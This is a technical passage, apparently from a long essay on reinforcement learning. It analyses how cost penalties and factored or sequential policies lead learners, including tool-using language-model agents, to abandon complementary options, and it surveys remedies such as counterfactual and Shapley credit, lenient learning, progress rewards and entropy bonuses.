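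Always moving left is the local optimum in this example. It is also a simple instance of the third theorem, because there is only one agent. The agent loses if it changes its policy a little, even though it would gain from changing it completely.

At θ = 0, only sequences with a single right move affect the slope. If the policy starts on the left, moving right once costs 2, moving back costs 1.6 after discounting, and the remaining steps cost 3.2. The total is 6.8 instead of 5, an increase of 1.8. If the policy starts on the right, moving right once lowers the total cost by 1.2. After discounting, these two cases have weights of 4.6 and 0.4, because the policy spends nearly all its time on the left. The slope of the total cost is therefore 4.6 × 1.8 − 0.4 × 1.2 = 7.8, so training pushes θ back to zero.

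DeWeese and Qu propose a k-step policy gradient to fix this. The learner draws a complete rule, in this case "always left" or "always right", and follows it for k steps, instead of drawing a new move at each step. Drawing "always right" therefore leads to k right moves in a row, which gives the learner time to collect the benefit of being on the right. The table shows how the calculation changes with k. Positive numbers mean the change makes things worse.

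| k | Extra cost of k right moves from the left | Extra cost from the right | Slope of total cost at θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | −1.20 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 0.84 | −2.16 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.07 | −2.93 | −1.1 |
| 4 | −0.54 | −3.54 | −2.1 |

The slope turns negative at k = 3, which is also where DeWeese and Qu find that the learner escapes. From the left, three right moves still lose slightly more than they gain. The runs that start on the right make the slope negative, and a learner that always started on the left would need k = 4 to escape.

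The method comes with a guarantee. At any point where k-step training can stop, the rules that the learner draws cost on average at most

8γᵏ·g_max/(1 − γ)

more than the best rule, where g_max is the largest cost of a single step. The bound shrinks by a constant factor each time k increases by 1, and it holds for any problem that meets the assumptions. It is also very loose. In the two-state example it is about 41 at k = 3, although the actual gap between the two rules is only 4.2. It doesn't rule out getting stuck at "always left" until k = 14.

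A larger k also increases the computation needed for the gradient, because the learner has to compare complete rules, and their number grows exponentially with the number of situations that a rule covers. DeWeese and Qu tested the method only on small simulated problems with known costs and left larger tests to future work.

One of those problems includes an explicit charge for changing course. Two agents each hold a 0 or a 1 and choose what to hold next. They earn 3 per step if both choose 0 and 10 per step if both choose 1, but each agent that changes its number is charged 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, always choosing 1 earns a total of 95.8 and always choosing 0 earns 24.2, yet ordinary gradient training can still get stuck at 0. If both agents hold 0, switching to 1 for a single step loses 12 overall, because the step earns only 7 more than staying at 0, while the charges are 10 for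 switching and another 9, after discounting, for switching back. The learner again escapes at k = 3, when it stays at 1 long enough to cover the charges.

This learner has a weight for each of the 16 possible pairs of the two agents' rules, so it can raise the probability that both agents choose 1 without raising the probability that either does so alone. It still gets stuck because it draws a new pair at each step. A joint policy over the options available at one moment therefore isn't enough if the benefit takes several steps to arrive. The number of steps the learner must commit to depends on the problem. In a third example, where two agents must walk to a better pair of buttons, the learner escapes only at k = 7.

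The trap can appear even when a single learner sees its exact position and can choose a different action in each one. DeWeese and Qu describe a row of seven squares with the learner starting in the middle. The left end gives a reward of 1 per step and the right end gives 20, but the two squares on the way to the right end each carry a penalty of 3. Always moving left yields a total reward of 7.29, while the stated penalties imply about 141 for always moving right. A learner that always moves left never visits the squares on the right, so training has no experience from which to improve its choices there. As long as those choices are bad, a single step to the right reduces its total reward, so the learner remains stuck.

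### Choosing the components in sequence

A joint policy avoids factoring by choosing among whole combinations of options, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional option. Twenty switches have 1,048,576 combinations, and a policy that starts by choosing among them evenly would turn on all twenty about once in a million attempts. *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) describes learning a joint policy directly as generally intractable because of this growth, and notes that most methods for training separate agents use a product of individual policies instead.

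A common compromise is to choose the components one after another, with each choice depending on the earlier ones. The learner decides about A, then decides about B knowing whether A is on. This is called an autoregressive policy, and language models write text the same way, one token at a time. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that such a policy can represent any joint policy, with little more computation than independent ones. *JointPPO* (2024) uses it to turn a problem with many agents into one with a single agent that generates all their actions in a specified order. But the agents can no longer act independently, since each needs to know what the earlier ones chose. That rules out the method for some teams of robots, but not for a single program choosing its own tools.

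For the two switches, let p again be the probability of turning A on, and let r be the probability of turning B on after A is on. Assume that the learner never turns on B alone. The average score is

J = p·(0.7r − 0.3)

because A always incurs its penalty, while B, when it follows A, adds a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.3. The slope in r is 0.7p, which is never negative. Training no longer discourages B for failing in attempts where A was off, and this is a real improvement over the factored policy.

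The learner can still stop turning A on before it learns to follow A with B. The slope in p is 0.7r − 0.3, which is negative until r exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. Until then, training makes the learner turn A on less often, which leaves fewer attempts in which it could learn to add B. If training adjusts the two probabilities directly and in small steps, the learner ends up with both switches on when p + r starts above 3/7. Otherwise, p reaches zero before r reaches 3/7. From p = 0.1 and r = 0.2, for instance, r has risen only to 0.22 by the time p reaches zero. If every starting pair were equally likely, about 9% would fail, compared with 18% for the factored policy.

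With a softmax, the probability p of choosing A never reaches zero, and with exact gradients it always recovers eventually. From the same start, p falls from 0.1 to about 0.055 before r passes 3/7 and p begins to rise. The low point depends heavily on the initial value of r, the probability that the learner follows A with B. If r starts at 0.05 instead of 0.2, p falls to about 0.00014, or roughly one attempt in 7,000. A real learner estimates its gradient from a limited number of rollouts, so it might not try A again for a long time. Sequential choice therefore removes the permanent trap in this problem, but the delay can be long enough to have the same practical effect.

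The order of the choices can also matter. In JointPPO, the more important agents act first and the supporting agents respond to them. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) calls autoregressive policies a dominant and highly effective way to model joint actions, but proposes generating the whole combination by gradual refinement, with no fixed order. Removing the order doesn't by itself make a rare combination appear more often in the data.

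The agent in the Lisbon example already chooses its tools in sequence, because it sees its search results before deciding whether to run code. Suppose it never runs code without searching first, using both tools always gives the right answer, and each call reduces the reward by 0.1. Searching is then worthwhile if the agent runs code after more than one in nine searches.

Longer chains are harder to learn. In the earlier case of five switches, with a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.1 each, suppose the learner goes on to the next switch half the time and gives up otherwise. Turning on the fifth switch after the other four adds 0.9 to the score. Turning on the fourth adds only 0.35 on average, because the learner follows it with the fifth only half the time. Turning on the third adds 0.075, but turning on the second lowers the average score by 0.063, and turning on the first lowers it by 0.131.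 A factored learner with the same probabilities would use all five switches less and less. The sequential learner begins to use the last three more often and the first two less often, so it has to learn the chain from the end backwards. It can practise the later choices only in attempts where it has already made the earlier ones.

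## How credit and blame reach a single option

When the Lisbon agent searches, runs code and answers correctly, it receives one reward for the whole attempt. That number doesn't show how much of the success came from the search and how much from the code. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each choice contributed to a shared outcome. Tumer, of NASA's Ames Research Center, calls the problem structural when it concerns one agent's contribution to a result that many agents produced. A score that comes only at the end adds a timing problem. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the two as coupled, because the learner must find out both who made the difference and when. A single program that uses several tools over several turns faces both problems.

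Policy gradient training gives every choice in a rollout the advantage of the whole rollout and relies on averaging over many rollouts to separate useful choices from useless ones. In the two-switch problem, A's average credit is its marginal value, v·q − c, where q is how often B is currently on. With v = 1 and c = 0.3, as before, A's average credit is −0.1 when q = 0.2.

### Games in which the better option looks worse

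Researchers on teams of agents have known about this effect since the 1990s. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced a penalty game in which two agents each choose one of three options without seeing the other's choice. Both receive the payoff in the table, where k is zero or negative.

| | Partner picks X | Partner picks Y | Partner picks Z |
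|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | k |
| Y | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Z | k | 0 | 10 |

If the partner picks each of the three options equally often, X and Z both average (10 + k)/3, and the safe option Y averages 2/3. X therefore looks worse than Y when k is below −8, even though X can earn 10 with the right partner choice and Y can earn at most 2. At k = −100, X averages −30.

Claus and Boutilier's agents were Q-learners, which keep a running estimate of the reward from each option and pick options with higher estimates more often, with less randomness over time. Claus and Boutilier argued that at k = −100, early random choices make X and Z unattractive and the agents almost certainly settle on Y. The same applies to agents that observe each other's choices and keep a separate estimate for every pair of choices. These agents learn that two X's give a reward of 10, but they still weight that 10 by how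 often the partner has picked X.

Plain Q-learning did better in later experiments. In *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012), it reached a pair worth 10 in 97% of 500 trials at k = −100. The averages against a partner that picks each option equally often determine only which way learning starts. If the partner gives up Z early, X averages more than Y once the partner picks X more than one time in six. Matignon and colleagues credit their result to a well-chosen schedule for reducing randomness, and they warn that changing a single setting of the schedule could make learning fail.

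This effect is usually called relative overgeneralisation. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, define it as a preference for a worse equilibrium because each agent's part in it does better against arbitrary choices by the others. They say it can arise only if every agent has at least three options. This holds for two agents that start by choosing evenly. Two switches that each start at 0.5 have a slope of 0.5v − c, which is positive whenever the pair's value v exceeds its total penalty 2c. But the rule can fail if each switch starts on only 20% of the time, or if there are three switches, even though each switch has only two options. With three switches at 0.5, the other two are both on in a quarter of attempts, so any penalty between v/4 and v/3 per switch makes the learner discard a set worth having.

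Claus and Boutilier's second example, the climbing game, is harder. *Can Good Learners Always Compensate for Poor Learners?* (Sullivan, Panait and colleagues, 2005) gives the game's payoffs as follows.

| | Partner picks X | Partner picks Y | Partner picks Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Y | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 5 |

When the partner picks each option equally often, the agent that chooses the row averages −6.33 from X, −5.67 from Y and 1.67 from Z. Z also has the best average for the agent that chooses the column, so both drift towards Z. From there, the row agent finds that switching to Y raises the reward from 5 to 6, and then the column agent finds that switching to Y raises it from 6 to 7. Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2019), in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same sequence and note that it ends there. Switching to X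 would increase an agent's average reward only if its partner already picked X in more than 47% of rounds.

Plain Q-learning found the best pair in 16% of Matignon and colleagues' trials and in 46% of Sullivan and colleagues' runs. The two experiments used different exploration schedules and lengths, so neither figure is a fixed property of the game.

### More accurate credit with the same average

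Since the shared reward mixes everyone's contributions, an obvious remedy is to isolate each one. A difference reward does this by subtracting the reward that the team would have received if one agent had taken some default action instead. For switch A, take "off" as the default. If B is on, A's credit is (v − 2c) − (−c) = v − c, or 0.7. If B is off, A's credit is −c, or −0.3. B's own penalty cancels out in both cases. But the average is

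q(v − c) + (1 − q)(−c) = v·q − c

which is the slope that the learner was already following.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) developed the best-known version, COMA, in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*. COMA trains a critic, a network that estimates the value of each combination of actions. It then compares the value of the action an agent took with the average value of all the actions that agent might have taken, holding the other agents' actions fixed. Foerster and colleagues show that subtracting this average adds zero to the expected gradient, and they guarantee convergence only to a locally optimal policy. In a related setting, ordinary training already follows the same quantity. *Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning of Continuous Deep Policies* (2015) shows that the units of a network trained by its method improve a difference-based objective without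 computing the difference.

Counterfactual credit can reduce noise in the learner's estimate of the slope. Suppose the learner works out the result with A on and with A off in every attempt, keeping B's setting unchanged. At p = q = 0.2, its estimate from one attempt then has a standard deviation of 0.40, compared with 0.66 for an ordinary update that uses the average score as its baseline. Ordinary updates therefore need about 2.7 times as many attempts to reach the same precision. But the slope is −0.1, so the more precise learner turns A off more reliably.

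*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that estimators with the same expectation differ only in variance. It concludes that an inaccurate counterfactual is not a problem, because every such estimator leads to the optimal policy. But in the two-switch problem, every such estimator leads a learner from the low start to leave both switches off.

Noise can still be the main obstacle in practice, particularly when many agents explore at once. COMA beat other methods of its type at controlling units in the video game StarCraft, although *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that newer methods have largely replaced it. Several recent methods apply the idea to language models. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) measures how the joint result changes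 when one agent is absent and the others stay fixed. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) also uses the same random draws in the real and hypothetical attempts, so that differences in luck aren't counted as an agent's contribution. This requires either stored results or tools that return the same result each time.

The algebra is consistent with an experiment in *COSAC* (2026) that may seem to contradict it. Several language-model agents answered the same multiple-choice question, and counterfactual credit had its largest lead under a complementary reward that depended on the agents agreeing on the right answer. This reward has no cost penalty, and under its formula an agent that switches from a wrong answer to the right one never lowers the team's reward, whatever the others do. The slope therefore never points away from the right answer, so a less noisy estimate of it can only help. The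 comparison covered only ten questions.

Removing a contribution to measure its effect can also distort the measurement. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) trains agents for separate regions of a scan and another agent to combine their findings. Counterfactual rewards did no better than one shared reward, and slightly worse on clinical measures. According to the paper, deleting one region's findings puts the combining agent in a situation it doesn't meet in normal use, so the measured difference partly reflects how well that agent handles missing findings. Deleting the census figures from the Lisbon agent's transcript and asking for a new answer would cause the same problem.

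### Credit that ignores the current policy

To get out of the trap, a credit rule has to average over something other than B's current behavior. The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, is one such rule. As *Shapley-Coop* (2025) explains it, the value considers how much an agent adds to every team it could join. With two switches there are two orders in which to add them. Adding A first contributes −c, because nothing works yet, and adding A second contributes v − c. The average is

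v/2 − c = 0.2

This formula does not depend on q, so A's share stays at 0.2 even when B is almost never on. That share equals the marginal value A would have if B were on half the time. B also gets 0.2, so the two shares add up to the pair's net reward of 0.4. With n switches that all have to be on, each gets v/n − c, which is positive exactly when v exceeds the total penalty nc.

This requires knowing what the pair would earn in attempts where the learner didn't use it. Suppose the learner instead divides only the reward it received. A then gets v/2 − c when B is on and −c when B is off, for an average of v·q/2 − c. Dividing the received reward fairly therefore widens the trap, because A's credit turns positive only when B is on more than 60% of the time, twice the original threshold of 30%.

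A more generous rule assumes that the necessary partner is present. *D++* (Rahmattalabi, Chung and colleagues, 2016) presents a reward for tightly coupled tasks, which need several agents to act together. The reward credits an agent as though extra partners had joined in. Under this rule, A would get v − c. A learner can also optimistically compare the best result it remembers with A on to the best with A off. The table gives the credit for A under each rule at q = 0.2, with v = 1 and three sets of penalties. The row for the best remembered result assumes that the learner has tried every combination at least once.

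| Rule | Penalty 0.3 each | Penalty 0.6 each | 0.6 for A, 0.1 for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over B's current behavior | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Shapley value | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| B assumed on | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Best remembered result | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Does the best policy use A? | yes | no | yes |

Assuming that B is on gives each switch credit for the whole reward, so the learner adopts a pair whose combined penalty exceeds that reward. The Shapley value has the right sign when the penalties are equal but fails in the last column, where it splits the reward evenly although A's penalty is much larger. A learner trained on it would drop A, keep B because B's share is 0.4, and incur B's penalty without getting the reward. Only the best remembered result has the right sign in all three columns. It compares complete combinations, so it doesn't have to divide a reward among their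 parts.

Shapley credit has nonetheless become popular for teams of language models. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trains tool-using agents on a mixture of three rewards: a shared one for accuracy, a Shapley-based one for each agent's marginal contribution, and one for efficient tool use. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) says that turning Shapley shares into a usable training signal is an open challenge. *Shapley-Coop* notes that in long tasks an agent often can't observe the eventual payoff of its contribution, which makes the contribution's value hard to measure directly.

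### Optimistic, hysteretic and lenient learners

Claus and Boutilier had already tested optimistic agents, which rate each option by its best possible pairing, in the penalty game at k = −10. These agents did poorly because X and Z both looked worth 10 and neither agent knew which the other would pick. Agents that also weighted each rating by how likely the partner was to match it reached a pair worth 10 every time. This confusion can't arise with the two switches, because they have only one best pair.

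Matignon and colleagues describe a simpler optimistic method, distributed Q-learning, which raises its estimate after a better result and ignores worse ones. It provably finds the best policy when results don't depend on chance. Their own method, hysteretic learning, is a compromise that uses a large learning rate for results above the current estimate and a small one for results below it.

Suppose the large rate is ten times the small one and B stays at q = 0.2. The estimate for A on settles where the upward and downward pulls balance:

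10 × 0.2 × (0.4 − Q) = 0.8 × (Q + 0.3)

This gives Q = 0.2, compared with the true average of −0.16. The estimate for A off settles near −0.01, so the learner now prefers A on. But it still falls into the trap and drops A if B is on in less than about 7% of attempts. With true averages, the threshold is 30%.

Lenient learning begins with optimistic estimates and gradually makes them more realistic. In Sullivan and colleagues' version, every option has a temperature that falls slightly each time the agent picks it. While the temperature is high, the agent usually ignores results below its estimate, on the assumption that its partner was still experimenting. As the temperature falls, the agent counts more of these results, until its estimate approaches a plain average. The change is needed because payoffs can be noisy, which the researchers test with two variants of the climbing game. In one,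 when both agents choose Y, they get 14 or 0 with equal probability, so the average is still 7 but the best result beats the 11 they get when both choose X. In the other, every payoff varies randomly.

| Learner | Source | No noise | One noisy payoff | All payoffs noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | Sullivan and colleagues | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| Best result only | Matignon and colleagues | 100% | 7% | not tested |
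| Hysteretic | Matignon and colleagues | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Lenient | Sullivan and colleagues | 99% | 99.8% | 93% |

The percentages are the share of runs that ended at the best pair. Purely optimistic learning does far worse after a single misleading payoff, and hysteretic learning fails completely when all the payoffs are noisy. Plain averaging gets mediocre results, but noise barely changes them.

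Noise would be an even worse problem for an optimistic agent, one that ranks its options by their best result, if it also incurred cost penalties. Suppose the Lisbon agent's guess from memory is right once in a thousand attempts. Its best remembered score would then be 1 for answering without tools and 0.8 for using both tools, after penalties of 0.1 per call. An optimistic agent would give up both tools because of one lucky guess, even though using them averages 0.8 and guessing averages 0.001.

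Both learners also have to be lenient. When Sullivan and colleagues paired a lenient learner with a plain one, the success rate fell to 47% in the climbing game without noise and to less than 0.1% with one noisy payoff. In an example run, the plain learner settled on Z early and the lenient one eventually followed. A single program that chooses all its options can avoid this mismatch by updating every component in the same way.

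Palmer and colleagues tested these methods on a larger problem, a grid world in which two firefighters have to make matching choices, with payoffs modelled on the climbing game. Hysteretic and lenient agents did well in a layout where they could see each other make the decisive choice, which resembles choosing in sequence, but settled on worse policies in a layout where they could not. In the second layout, high but unreliable rewards misled lenient agents if they stayed lenient, and relative overgeneralisation returned if they moved to averages. Palmer and colleagues then discarded whole episodes whose total reward fell outside a gradually widening interval, so that failed coordination no longer lowered the estimates. This method consistently found the best joint policy in both layouts. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement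 Learning*, returned to optimism with a method that samples possible next states and learns from the one with the highest estimated value. It often beat existing methods in tasks prone to relative overgeneralisation.

### Rewarding progress before the answer is right

All of these methods change how the learner interprets the reward, not the reward itself. Another way to protect a complementary option is to reward what it achieves before the other choices are in place. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) describes such a method, called DARS. DARS breaks a task into conditions and records which ones depend on which. In a shopping task, the size and scent conditions depend on the agent having picked a lotion, while the price limit is independent. After each attempt, a language model marks the steps that established,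 broke or repaired a condition.

A fixed formula averages these marks over all conditions to give a progress score between 0 and 1. An established condition counts fully if everything it depends on is intact. If something it depends on is broken, its weight falls, by default to 37% when the break is one link away in the graph and 14% when it is two. Each step's reward is the change in the score. If the agent picks body wash by mistake, that step loses credit, and the size and scent count for less until the agent corrects it, while the price keeps its full weight.

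For the Lisbon question, the conditions might be correct figures for each city and a correct comparison that depends on both. A search that found the figures would then earn some reward even if the agent later got the calculation wrong. In the earlier formula for an option with some value of its own, a + s·q − c, the progress reward increases a. If a reaches c, the search offsets its penalty even when the code adds nothing.

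In the paper's tests on questions that require searching, agents trained with DARS searched before answering each of 350 unseen questions. Agents trained with GiGPO, the method DARS builds on, answered without searching in 31% of cases. Chen, Zhang and colleagues call this comparison descriptive, not causal. Accuracy on unseen questions rose from 39.5% to 41.6%. In simulated household tasks, a small model's success rate rose from 86.9% to 96.9% with the same training budget, but a larger model gained only half a percentage point because its success rate was already near the maximum. The household results come from single training runs.

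The graph's structure matters, as does the extra reward. In the shopping tasks, replacing the graph with a chain, in which every condition depends on the one before, lowered the success rate from 63.2% to 49.0%. In the chain, an early mistake removed credit from unrelated later work.

Rewarding progress can also cause the opposite problem from a cost penalty. With the progress reward alone, the search agents eventually searched over and over without answering. With only a second reward, meant to make them commit to an answer, they stopped searching. The gain over GiGPO appeared only when training used both. The method needs tasks with identifiable prerequisites, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues leave open whether it works for open-ended ones. Apart from a small penalty for invalid actions, the tasks' own rewards included no deductions for acting, so these experiments don't test whether progress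 rewards would keep an agent from discarding a search tool when every call is penalized.

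## Why a discarded option rarely comes back

A reinforcement learner generates its own examples by acting, so when it uses an option less often, it also collects less evidence about what the option can do. It may therefore never correct a decision to drop the option, even one based on very little experience. A program that learns from a fixed set of examples can recover from an early mistake because the examples that contradict the mistake stay in the set.

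In the two-switch problem with v = 1 and c = 0.3, suppose p and q have both fallen to 0.05. In 400 attempts, the learner on average turns both switches on once, one switch alone 38 times, and neither switch 361 times. The one success adds 0.4 to the total score, and the 38 lone uses subtract 11.4. The learner therefore gets only one example of what the pair can earn. The imbalance grows as the probabilities fall, from 8 lone uses per success at p = q = 0.2 to 198 at 0.01.

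### Slopes that vanish

Removing the penalty at this point would seem to solve the problem. With c = 0, the slope in p is simply q, which is positive, and the learner that adjusted its probabilities directly climbed from 0.01 to 1 in twelve steps. But a neural network usually adjusts logits, and the slope for a switch's logit has an extra factor of p(1 − p). If the two probabilities are equal, the slope is

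p(1 − p) × p = p²(1 − p)

This is 0.032 at p = 0.2 and 0.000099 at p = 0.01, which is about 320 times smaller. One factor of p appears because the other switch is rarely on. The second factor comes from the softmax scaling described earlier.

The table shows how long recovery takes without a penalty if each step adds the whole slope to each logit.

| p and q when the penalty ends | Attempts per success | Slope for each logit | Steps to reach 0.5 |
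|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25 | 0.032 | 23 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 0.0024 | about 250 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.0001 | about 5,200 |

These steps use exact slopes, but a real learner has to estimate them from its attempts. Without a penalty, every attempt scores 0 unless both switches are on. If the learner compares attempts in groups of eight, as many language-model agents do, only about one group in 1,250 contains a success at p = q = 0.01. In the other groups, the advantages are zero and the policy doesn't change.

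Long sequences can make the gradient vanish even when no single action is rare. Agarwal and colleagues analyse a chain of states with four actions in each and a single reward at the far end. If the action that leads towards the reward has a probability below 1/4 in every state, the gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4) for a long enough chain, where H is the number of states between the two ends. At H = 600 this is below 10⁻⁷¹, too small for the single-precision numbers common in neural networks. Many higher-order derivatives are just as small, so methods that also use the curvature of the score have the same problem.

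This chain has no penalty, and the gradients are exact. The result applies to methods that follow the gradient. Agarwal and colleagues point out that algorithms designed for exploration can solve the same chain with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with its length.

### Lucky and unlucky batches

The starting point alone determines where the two-switch learner ends up if it uses exact slopes, but chance also matters when it estimates them from sampled attempts. Suppose the learner starts at p = q = 0.35, slightly above the threshold of 0.3, and updates after every 16 attempts. On average, about two attempts per batch turn both switches on, but 12% of batches contain no such attempt. One of these batches might have four uses of A alone, four of B alone and eight attempts with both off. If the baseline is the true average score and each probability moves by half its estimated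 slope, this batch lowers both probabilities to 0.28, and from there the average update moves them towards zero.

The opposite can happen to a learner that starts at 0.25. It averages one success per batch, but 7% of batches contain at least three. A batch with three successes, three attempts with each switch on alone, and seven with both off raises both probabilities to 0.35. Larger batches make both accidents rarer, which protects the learner that starts at 0.35 but makes failure more likely for the one that starts at 0.25.

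Sampling can trap a learner even in a problem where exact gradients always lead to the best choice. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) studies a choice between one action that always earns 1 and another that always earns 0, using natural policy gradient with a fixed baseline of −1. The worthless action has an advantage of 0 − (−1) = +1, so training makes it more likely each time the learner picks it. The better action has an advantage of +2, and the average update favors it. But if the learner happens to pick the worthless action several times in a row, that action can become so likely that the learner never picks the better one again.

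Chung and colleagues ran this 100 times with each of three step sizes. The learner got stuck on the worthless action in 5%, 14% and 22% of runs, from the smallest step size to the largest. They also proved a lower limit on the probability that the learner picks the worthless action forever. That probability is at least 54% for a learner that starts with a 20% chance of picking the better action and uses a step size of 0.5.

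In committal behavior, training reinforces whatever the learner has just done, whether or not it was a good choice. A lower baseline makes this more likely because more outcomes count as better than expected. A test with three actions, worth 1, 0.7 and 0, compared two baselines that gave equally noisy gradient estimates. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best action, while some runs with the lower one settled on the action worth 0.7. Some runs also failed with the baseline that minimized the noise, so reducing noise isn't always an improvement.

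The runs that used the policy's own average score as the baseline all succeeded. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that sampled natural policy gradient with this kind of baseline converges to the best policy when rewards don't vary by chance. This is reassuring because the average is the most common baseline in practice.

Cost penalties nonetheless make doing nothing look better than average, as they do at the low start of the two-switch problem. A baseline of 0.2, between the scores of 0 for doing nothing and 0.4 for the pair, would give doing nothing a negative advantage. Chung and colleagues show that a baseline between the best and second-best scores makes every update in their three-action example favor the best action. But a designer seldom knows these scores beforehand. A baseline also leaves the average update unchanged, as counterfactual credit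 does, so it can't remove the factored learner's trap.

### Fast learning and the chance of getting stuck

Natural policy gradient, described earlier as a cure for slow softmax training, is reliably faster only with exact gradients. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) prove in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* that, with exact gradients, the gap to the best score shrinks exponentially under the natural method, but only in proportion to 1/t after t steps under ordinary softmax training. When the learner has to sample its own actions, ordinary softmax training still converges to the best policy in probability, while the natural method without a baseline has a positive probability of settling on any of the worse actions.

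Their explanation uses the committal rate, which is how quickly the total probability of all other actions would shrink if the learner kept picking the same one. If that probability shrinks like 1/t, its sum over all future steps is infinite, so the learner will eventually try something else. If it shrinks exponentially, the sum is finite, and the learner has a real chance of never trying anything else.

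Mei and colleagues show that a learner that has only its own samples to learn from cannot avoid this trade-off. It can converge to the best policy with certainty, but no faster than 1/t, or it can converge faster with some probability of failure. Their proofs assume rewards without noise, and they leave open which conclusions hold for noisy rewards. Convergence in the limit can also be of little practical use. Chung and colleagues prove that ordinary policy gradient with a negative baseline eventually gets away from the worse action, but in their experiments it could still remain stuck near that action.

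The same pattern appeared in a task with many steps, a ten-by-ten grid divided into four rooms. The learner starts in one room, the two adjacent rooms contain goals worth 0.3 and 0.6, and the furthest room contains a goal worth 1. With the lowest baseline, the learner settled on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. Learners with higher baselines kept acting randomly for longer and earned more, but they didn't fully converge to the best policy.

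One remedy is to choose actions with a policy other than the one being trained. For example, the learner could follow its own policy half the time and act at random the other half, then reweight the results to correct for the difference. Chung and colleagues prove that this leads to the best single action with any bounded baseline, as long as no action's probability of being tried falls too quickly. The guarantee covers the two-switch problem if each combination of switches counts as one action. The remedy doesn't help a factored learner, because reweighting restores the same average slope, so the learner would keep lowering both probabilities even though it still saw successes.

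### Machines that learn to keep still

In Continuous Mountain Car, a standard test for control algorithms, a penalty on effort can prevent a learner from ever finding a reward. A car in a valley has too weak an engine to drive straight up to a flag, so it must first climb the opposite slope to gain momentum. The reward for reaching the flag is 100, and the penalty for an acceleration of a, which lies between −1 and 1, is 0.1·a² per step. A car that accelerates fully for 1,000 steps without reaching the flag loses 100, while a car that stands still loses nothing. The accelerations are complementary because each is useful only as part of a sequence that builds up enough speed.

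In *GEP-PG*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) tested how often DDPG, then a leading method for continuous control, reached the flag. In 1,000 trials of up to 50,000 steps each, it succeeded 22% of the time when it explored by adding noise to its actions, and 42% when it added noise to its network's parameters. They also tested a goal exploration process, which ignores the reward. It first tries random controllers, then repeatedly picks a random target, such as a position to reach, and slightly alters the controller that has come closest to it. This process always found the flag within 50,000 steps and needed fewer than 4,000 on average.

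The process often reached the flag while its controllers were still essentially random, so the flag isn't hard to find. Colas and colleagues conclude that the penalty was steering DDPG away from the flag before its first success. This is strong evidence that DDPG discarded the option too early, although the two methods differ in how they search as well as in how they use the reward. Running DDPG without the energy penalty would have tested the explanation more directly.

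A second task, Half-Cheetah, has a similar penalty but didn't cause the same problem. A simulated two-legged body earns reward at every step for its forward speed, so even a clumsy movement can offset some of its penalty. DDPG did about as well without exploration noise as with the standard action noise. The effort penalty therefore seems much more harmful when the learner gets a reward only at the end of a successful sequence.

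Colas and colleagues also gave DDPG a store of attempts collected by the goal exploration process. DDPG can learn from attempts that its current policy would no longer make, so the stored attempts avoid the loss of data described above. On Half-Cheetah, they raised the average final score of the version with parameter noise from 4,961 to 5,740. On Mountain Car they helped only slightly, and DDPG still did worse than the exploration process alone. The approach doesn't suit methods that learn only from their current policy's attempts, as many methods for training language-model agents do.

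### Rewarding randomness

A more common remedy is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the policy random. The entropy of one switch is

−p·log p − (1 − p)·log(1 − p)

It is zero when the switch is always on or always off, and largest at p = 0.5. If training adds β times the entropy of both switches to the score, the slope in p becomes

q − 0.3 + β·log((1 − p)/p)

The last term grows without limit as p approaches zero, so neither probability can reach zero. A large enough β also removes the low equilibrium where the learner used to get stuck. The table gives the results when p and q start equal.

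| β | Low equilibrium | Start needed to avoid it | High equilibrium | Average score there, without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | above 0.30 | 1 | 0.400 |
| 0.05 | 0.003 | above 0.24 | above 0.9999 | 0.400 |
| 0.08 | 0.035 | above 0.18 | 0.9998 | 0.400 |
| 0.1 | none | any | 0.999 | 0.399 |
| 0.2 | none | any | 0.965 | 0.353 |
| 0.5 | none | any | 0.682 | 0.056 |

The low equilibrium disappears once β exceeds about 0.091. At β = 0.1, the learner reaches the high equilibrium even from unequal starts, and the remaining randomness lowers its average score by only about 0.001. A bonus five times as large removes the low equilibrium just as reliably but eliminates most of the gain from the pair.

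This works because the bonus pulls each probability towards one half, which is above the two-switch threshold of 0.3. With five switches and a penalty of 0.1 each, the threshold is about 0.56, which is above one half, so there is an equilibrium below one half however large β is. If a factored learner needs many switches at once and starts with low probabilities, an entropy bonus therefore can't raise them past the threshold.

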